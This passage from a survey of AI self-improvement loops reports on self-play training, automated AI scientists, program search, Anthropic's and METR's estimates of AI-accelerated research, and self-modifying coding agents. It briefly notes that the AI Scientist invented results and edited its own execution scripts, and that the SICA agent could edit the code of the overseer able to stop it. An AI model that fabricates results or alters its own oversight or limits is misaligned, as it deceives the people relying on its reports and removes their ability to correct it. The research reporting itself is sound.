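Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed human questions and answers from the training loop altogether. They made two copies of a base model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, the answer that the system treats as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

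1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. A problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full reward of 1, and one on which eight agree earns 0.4. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven answers agreed, with the majority answer as its target.

Qwen3-4B started with an average of 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives its scores after each round, along with the share of labels that Google's Gemini model judged correct. It also shows a version in which one model played both roles:

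| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

With two models, the first round added 5.5 points, the next two together added about 1, and the fourth lowered the score by 2.6. The Challenger's training does not explain all of the first gain, since problems from an untrained Challenger were enough to reach 45.0.

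The Challenger learned to write harder problems. The Solver from round one got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's. Harder problems made the majority answer less reliable, so the Solver increasingly trained on its own mistakes. A separate check using GPT-4o rated more labels correct than Gemini did, but the share still fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Labels were even less accurate when one model played both roles. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

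Something besides wrong labels must have contributed to the decline. A smaller version with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion version kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues think the data may also have become too narrow, because a model that trains only on its own output can lose variety and reinforce its biases. They did not test this directly, but removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. Chen and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained on self-generated data produced a narrower range of outputs or performed worse.

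More recent loops bring in information from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's two roles but shows the Challenger a few human examples and adds human problems of medium difficulty to the Solver's training. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions and another learns to answer them by searching for documents, so the training signal depends partly on what the search finds. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge alongside the other two models, with a set of preference pairs fixed in advance.

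## Automated AI scientists and program search

R-Zero's models wrote their own practice problems, but people designed the training method. Starting in 2024, several groups used language models for some of that design work, having them propose machine learning ideas, then write and run code to test them. A discovery made this way could improve the next model and make further discoveries easier, but only if someone applies it to the system that produced it.

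### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed the AI Scientist with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Chris Lu and colleagues presented the first version in *The AI Scientist* (2024). It starts from a small working program that people supply, such as one that trains a toy language model, and goes through five stages:

1. A language model proposes ideas for changing the program and searches the literature to see whether they are new.
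2. The model edits the code to test an idea.
3. The system runs the experiments in a sandbox, and the model uses the results to plan further runs.
4. The model plots the results and writes a full paper, including a review of earlier work.
5. A language model reviews the paper and scores it as a conference referee would.

The team put the cost at less than $15 a paper, not counting model pretraining. Some of the papers scored above the acceptance threshold of a leading conference, but the scores came only from the system's own automated reviewer.

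Joeran Beel and colleagues tested this version independently in 2025, and coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail. The literature search classed well-known techniques as new, some papers contained invented results, and the typical paper cited only five works. Beel and colleagues were still impressed that a complete draft cost $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work.

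Yutaro Yamada and colleagues introduced a second version in 2025 that no longer needed a starting program written by people. It explored experiments as a tree, trying several variants and continuing from the most promising. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team had picked the three papers from a larger set, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference. The team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

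The group's 2026 paper in *Nature* covers both versions and reports that the automated reviewer's scores rose with newer base models. Other companies had trained those models on their own hardware, so the AI Scientist's discoveries did not contribute to this improvement. The system did not use its papers to redesign its pipeline or train its base model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the system edited its own execution scripts. It also describes a possible future archive of knowledge that would grow with each paper.

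### AlphaEvolve: search with an automatic scorer

Research papers are hard to score automatically. AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works only on problems whose solutions a program can score. A person supplies a description of the goal, an initial program and an evaluator.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and asks language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the new versions, then adds the best correct ones to the database, where they can become starting points for later changes. To stop one early success from dominating the search, the system can evolve several populations separately or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

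The cycle closely resembles AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search, except that a language model proposes the changes. It still needs a good evaluator, because a score that omits a requirement will favour programs that violate it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their goals before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

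The method does not require Google's hardware. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and achieved good results for their cost with open-weight models. The comparison with AlphaEvolve did not equalize budgets, so it cannot show which system searches more efficiently. CodeEvolve also beat two other open systems on 6 of 9 problems on equal budgets.

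### What a 1% saving adds to the next round

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's uses. The first two produced savings in Google's own computing:

- In its data centres, Google assigns jobs to machines that each have limited processing power and memory. A machine with no memory left may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for placing jobs, which Google says recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.
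- Training Google's Gemini models involves multiplying very large matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide these multiplications into smaller pieces. The operation ran 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the second saving fed back into AlphaEvolve through its base model. Google's engineers chose the problem and deployed the solution, and the work ran on Google's compute.

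The two figures for Gemini also imply a limit on how much training time could be saved by speeding up this operation. Running 23% faster cuts the operation's own time by about 19%. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the operation must have taken up only about 5% of training, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving lets the same hardware do 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, times as much work. Suppose, generously, that all of AlphaEvolve's searching speeds up by that factor, and that the size of the next saving is proportional to the amount of searching. The second round would then save 1.0101% instead of 1%. If further savings never became harder to find, the hardware could do 11.1% more work after ten rounds than at the start. Ten savings of 1% with no feedback between them would give 10.6%, so the feedback adds half a percentage point.

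Even that small advantage would disappear if each round's savings were 2% harder to find than the last. Each gain would then be about 1% smaller than the one before (1.0101 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99). The 0.7% saving in the data centres has an even weaker effect, because Google spreads it across all its services.

The value of such a saving also depends on how much hardware a company has. A 0.7% saving frees the equivalent of 7,000 chips at a company with a million, but only 7 at a company with 1,000. The same search for improvements can therefore be worthwhile for the larger company but not for the smaller one.

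### Autoresearch: the same idea on one GPU

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much cheaper loop called autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes instructions in a text file, and a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model. Each version of the program trains the model for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better and undoes it otherwise. The loop can make about 100 attempts overnight, which takes a little over eight GPU-hours, plus the cost of running the agent's model.

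Karpathy ran a version of the loop for about two days on nanochat, his open-source project for training small chatbots. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction.

The agent found the changes on a smaller model, and Karpathy measured the saving on a larger one, which makes chance a less likely explanation. This check matters because choosing the best of 700 noisy results could easily produce a false gain, as in the loop of useless changes that Chen and colleagues analyze.

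The saving is much larger than the 1% AlphaEvolve found for Gemini, probably because a small project has more easy improvements left than a program that large teams have already tuned. The improved code trains nanochat's models, but the agent runs on a much stronger commercial model that someone else trained, so nothing the agent found made that model better at proposing the next change. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that efforts like Karpathy's have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

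### Anthropic's account of its own research

A company that trains frontier models can close the loop that autoresearch leaves open, because the model its researchers use can help build its successor. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Most of those in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026:

| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
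|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | Median of about 4 times in March 2026 | 130 people judging themselves |
| Speed-up of a fixed program that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People set the goal and the score |
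| Model's suggested next step beats the researcher's | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |
| Research and development work that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Claude rated the work |

Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain and that the true effect in March was probably somewhat below the staff estimate. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Surveys are also a doubtful source. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse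 questions.

The speed-up test is the closest of these to a swap test, because every model starts from the same code and must pass the same checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Later models are much better at this kind of research task, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from earlier models' help, since building each new Claude also took human work and a great deal of compute.

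The 26% figure comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

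"Leading" a task means Claude can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The index measures who does the work, and research could be largely automated without progressing any faster if experiments or human decisions limit the pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

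METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

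The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's early scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Given this uncertainty, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

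Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that ability jumped once, without a lasting change in the pace of progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, or 0.72 of the 0.9 increase if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The gains therefore seem to come largely from better software, but Anthropic still ran its experiments on a very large and growing supply of compute.

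Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

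Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

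A doubled pace implies a much larger change in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning:

1. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
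2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). Researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present speed-up is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. On the same assumptions, if AI multiplied research labour by ten at a laboratory with a fixed budget for experiments, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A shortage of chips would still limit progress even with abundant AI researchers.

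Anthropic's loop is recursive in structure because Claude helps write and test the software that produces the next Claude, on Anthropic's own compute. People still choose most of the research directions. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described signs that this might change soon. METR's figures compare two periods and don't include a test that swaps an earlier Claude for a later one.

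### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has also tested agents on alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score is the share of a gap that a method recovers:

(result − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score when trained on correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

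If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it deploys.

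In a broader study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work on ten problems, including deception, in small open models. The agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tested it on a benchmark and revised it. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat the researchers' methods overall. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the measured safety gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

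This is good evidence of a product gain. The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used during development, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, without reducing the models' general abilities. The result is weaker evidence about the relative skill of people and agents, because the agents could make many more attempts. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

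The methods changed the small open models, not the Claude models doing the research. Anthropic could apply similar methods to a future Claude, but the study does not test whether that would produce a better alignment researcher.

### Judging proposals before testing them

All these agents could measure each attempt and learn from the result, but much of research consists of deciding which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, across 92 pairs. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test uses only judgments in which they reported strong confidence.

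Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced human would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than chance.

This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude chose a better next step than its researchers 64% of the time. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor, and the judge was another Claude model that could see how the session turned out. TASTE is also limited because it measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred proposals would have produced better results.

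Poor judgment about which ideas to test matters less when experiments are cheap. An agent that can test an idea for $20 can try 100 of them for $2,000 and keep the best. If each test requires a $100,000 training run, $1 million covers only ten ideas.

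## Coding agents that rewrite their own source code

In 2025 several groups built coding agents that modify their own scaffolds. Changing a scaffold is one of the cheaper experiments in AI research because nobody has to retrain a model, and running the new version on 60 programming tasks costs at most a few hundred dollars in model calls.

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Its own scaffold is a set of files, so changing the scaffold is the kind of work the agent already does. Earlier loops lacked this overlap. STOP's improver, for example, could get better at parity problems without getting better at rewriting itself. A coding agent that builds a better editing tool can use it both to fix other people's software and to make its next change to itself. Self-improvement still requires someone or something to decide what to change,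 whereas an agent fixing a bug can find out what is wrong from the bug report.

Most of these projects measure progress on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass tests it has not seen. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages, and most of the exercises involve writing a single file from scratch.

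### SICA: the best version writes the next one

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that edits its whole codebase. The first version could open files, overwrite them and run commands. It also had an overseer, a separate model call that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent had got stuck or strayed from its task, and could stop it. SICA could edit the overseer's code too.

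In each round, the best version so far reads an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and writes the code for it. SICA then runs the new version on the benchmarks and stores the results. The ranking depends on cost and speed as well as accuracy:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Running out of time halves the agent's utility *U*. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. Even a failure can score well if it is quick, since giving up immediately at no cost would earn 0.5, the same as a correct answer that cost $10 and took almost 300 seconds.

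Over 15 rounds, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% and finished at 51%. Along the way, it fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13. The run cost about $7,000 in model calls. On 50 contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

Much of SICA's early gain on SWE-bench came from faster editing. The first version had to rewrite an entire file to change one line, and Robeyns and colleagues say their five-minute limit probably held its score below what the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could normally reach. SICA also used the same 50 tasks to choose which version would write the next one, so the tasks were not held out.

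A second experiment, on mathematics and science questions, produced little improvement. SICA could call OpenAI's o3-mini for help with reasoning. By itself, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, while the complete agent averaged 76%. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that some of SICA's additions interrupted o3-mini's reasoning.

SICA also had trouble proposing good changes. A poor early idea, such as caching open files, tended to lead to similar ones, and each required a long editing session and a full run of the benchmarks.

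### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried to avoid such dead ends by allowing almost any earlier version to be the starting point for the next change. One iteration of their system, the DGM, has six steps:

1. Choose a parent. The DGM picks an agent from its archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).
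2. Read its failure logs. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the hidden tests.
3. Propose a feature. The o1 model chooses one general improvement and describes it in the style of a GitHub issue, a request that programmers post on a software project's page.
4. Edit the code. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
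5. Test the child. It first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. In the SWE-bench experiment, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
6. Archive it. The DGM keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and discards the rest.

The formula in step 1 gives more weight to agents with fewer children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to choose it. In the SWE-bench experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

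### Scores, costs and what changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark, producing one new agent per iteration. On SWE-bench the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that these scores come from a staged subset of the benchmark, which the DGM also used to select agents.

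The DGM's Polyglot score rose more on the 50 exercises it used than on the rest of the benchmark. On those 50, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, which implies a gain of about 14 points on the exercises outside the subset.

The o1 model's input included the hidden tests, so its output could have contained hints that helped with particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or code changes. The agents also improved on a benchmark they had not evolved on, which is further evidence against it. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from 14.2% for the starting agent, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

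The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing was probably the largest expense. A 60-task test cost about $350, so testing the roughly 41 of 80 new agents that could still edit code would have cost around $14,000. Later projects have tried to reduce this cost. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes one, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent that evolves along with the coding agent provides a signal on each Polyglot task before the full test.

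The starting agent had only a command line and an editor that displayed and replaced whole files. The DGM improved both its tools and its way of working:

- The editor could show a range of lines and replace a specific piece of text.
- The agent made several attempts at a task and took earlier attempts into account.
- Another model call compared the solutions and chose the best.

Making several attempts at a task takes more computation than making one, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each task.

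The DGM could not change its base model, the rule for choosing parents or the way it maintained the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the step that generates instructions for each change was also written by people and fixed. The DGM could therefore get better at carrying out changes, but not at deciding which ones to make.

### How much did self-modification add?

The researchers compared the full DGM with three restricted versions, each run for the same number of iterations:

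| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the highest-scoring agent as parent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working version makes changes | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed improver, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full DGM's gain, so ordinary search by an unchanging agent accounts for most of the improvement. Without an archive, one bad change made every later improvement harder, and the Polyglot score did not rise.

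The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench are evidence that the rewritten agents were better improvers, as is the larger share of new agents that could still edit code (51.3% in the full DGM, compared with 32.5% with the fixed improver). On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is unlikely to be due to luck in a single run.

But the two searches soon had different agents to work on, so this was not a swap test. The full DGM also cost more, at $22,000 on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for each of the versions without self-modification or without an archive. Part of the difference may be because more of the full DGM's agents worked and went on to further tests. With equal spending, the fixed improver could have run for longer, although its progress had slowed early.

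### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). After each search had finished, they found the best score among each agent's descendants and measured how well it correlated with the score the search had used to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

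The correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' success was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the DGM, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that barely improved, while some weaker agents had much more successful descendants.

The team's own system, the HGM, scores an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of all the clade's attempted tasks that were solved. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 60, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 36 of 60. The DGM's scoring would rank A higher, with 60% against 40%. The HGM would rank B higher, because B's clade solved 44 of 80 tasks (55%) and A's solved 32 of 80 (40%).

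The HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose an agent. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range of plausible success rates, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when a clade has attempted few tasks, so the HGM sometimes picks an untested agent over one from the clade with the highest share. It explores less as the budget runs out.

The HGM also separates testing agents from creating new ones. The DGM gives each working child a whole batch of tasks, but the HGM assigns one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates another agent only when the number of agents is no more than *N*^0.6, where *N* is the number of task attempts so far. After 800 attempts, this allows about 55 agents.

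Clade scores predicted the success of descendants better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results, and without that weighting the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for SICA. A clade score is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent makes improvements. Children inherit their parent's code, so if the parent is good at programming, its clade can score well even if the parent's changes add nothing.

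Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues prove that knowing each clade's true potential would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions in a simplified setting. In this setting, only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every change uses the same amount. The HGM only estimates each clade's potential, so the proof doesn't guarantee that its choices are optimal.

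In a direct comparison, SICA, the DGM and the HGM started from the same agent, each with a limit of 800 task attempts. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 40%, SICA reached 50.0%, the DGM 53.3% and the HGM 56.7%. The DGM solved only two more tasks than SICA, and the HGM only two more than the DGM, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. SICA also stopped improving less than halfway through because its prompts had become too long for the model. The HGM's saving in computation is clearer, as it used 517 processor-hours compared with the DGM's 1,231.

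A longer run of 8,000 attempts started from a better agent and raised its score on all of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks that the search had not used, taken from another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. Its ancestor solved 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same base model, one task fewer than the final agent.

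### The Mendel Gödel Machine: learning from comparisons

The DGM and the HGM base each change on one failed attempt, which may reflect an oddity of the task more than a weakness in the agent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, published in August 2026, kept the HGM's method of selection but gave the agent more evidence. Their system, the MGM, has two additional kinds of change:

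- The agent compares its attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a recurring fault.
- The agent compares its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. It can then adapt the other agent's approach to its own code.

These comparisons reuse logs the search already produced, so they require no extra tests. The MGM gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, to create more chances to compare.

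The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model small enough to run on modest hardware. From the same starting point, the HGM and the MGM each made 24 changes and 200 task attempts. On 60 Polyglot exercises, the score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the HGM and to 93.2% with the MGM. The MGM's score was higher than the published Polyglot score of the much larger GPT-5. Without the comparison across tasks, the MGM reached 79.7%, and without the comparison across agents it reached 74.6%. The full run took about 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 320 GPU-hours.

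Liu and colleagues then froze the Polyglot agents and tested them on held-out tasks from two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM agent | MGM agent | MGM gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot exercises used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% | 42.4 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder tasks in large codebases | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 10.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, tasks in nine languages | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 13.3 points |

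The MGM's gains on the held-out tasks were less than a third as large as its gain on Polyglot. The agent's new working methods probably suit short, self-contained exercises better than work on large codebases. Memorization of the 60 exercises doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the agent did about as well on all 225. Both held-out gains are still substantial, while the HGM's agent got slightly worse on one benchmark and barely improved on the other. The team acknowledges that its budget allowed few independent runs, so the size of the MGM's advantage is uncertain.

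### Scaffold gains against base-model gains

A user can often improve a coding agent more simply by switching its scaffold to a newer or stronger base model. Several of these projects tested their agents with more than one model, which allows a comparison.

The cleanest example is *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has no separate improvement run. The agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. After every step, a reminder prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. In one task, the agent wrote a program to display library records stored in an unusual format. It does not save its tools for later tasks, so each problem starts from the same scaffold.

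The table gives scores for each combination of scaffold and model:

| Agent and test | Change of model | Original scaffold and model | New scaffold only | New model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, full Polyglot | o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| DGM, SWE-bench subset | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| HGM, held-out SWE-bench Lite | GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 | 34.8% | 40.1% | – | 47.8% |
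| MGM, 60 SWE-bench tasks | Qwen3.6 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3% | 78.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5-mini to Gemini 3 Pro | 59.8% | 63.0% | 74.2% | 77.4% |

On Polyglot, switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the score more than 80 iterations of self-modification did. Even the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the DGM's starting scaffold, above the evolved agent's 30.7% with o3-mini. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold added only 1.2 points, or three exercises. The DGM seems to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

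The DGM's SWE-bench result is the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the original scaffold, but it gained 40.5 points from the evolved one. The original scaffold's crude editor probably kept the newer model from using much of its ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gained 30 points from the MGM's scaffold, after doing much worse than Qwen with the original.

Scaffold gains therefore depend heavily on how good the first scaffold was. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a gain of 30 points for the DGM, which started at 20%, and 36 points for SICA, which started at 17%. Two methods that started at 70.6%, including Live-SWE-agent, gained 4.8 and 1.4 points. The tests and models differ, but the pattern fits the results in the table. With GPT-5-mini, the simple mini-SWE-agent scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, only 1.6 points below the agent the HGM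 produced after 8,000 task attempts. Much of the HGM's search may have gone into reaching the performance of a short program that people had already written.

With this better starting scaffold, writing tools during the task added 3.2 to 4.8 points for each of the four models Xia and colleagues tested on the full benchmark, while the choice of model made a difference of 14.4 points. The cost per task stayed about the same for three models and rose from $0.56 to $0.68 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

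A developer with few chips can still benefit from a better scaffold, especially with a small open model like the one the MGM used. But the model has to be good enough to make useful changes. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, solved 44% with the plain scaffold but only 14% when asked to build its own tools. It often misunderstood what the tools were for and got stuck in loops.

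## Loops that also rewrite or replace the improver

The DGM could not edit the step that decided which changes to make. Later projects removed this limit, some by letting the system edit the procedure that proposes changes, and others by having a new agent take over from the agent that produced it.

### What Hyperagents made editable

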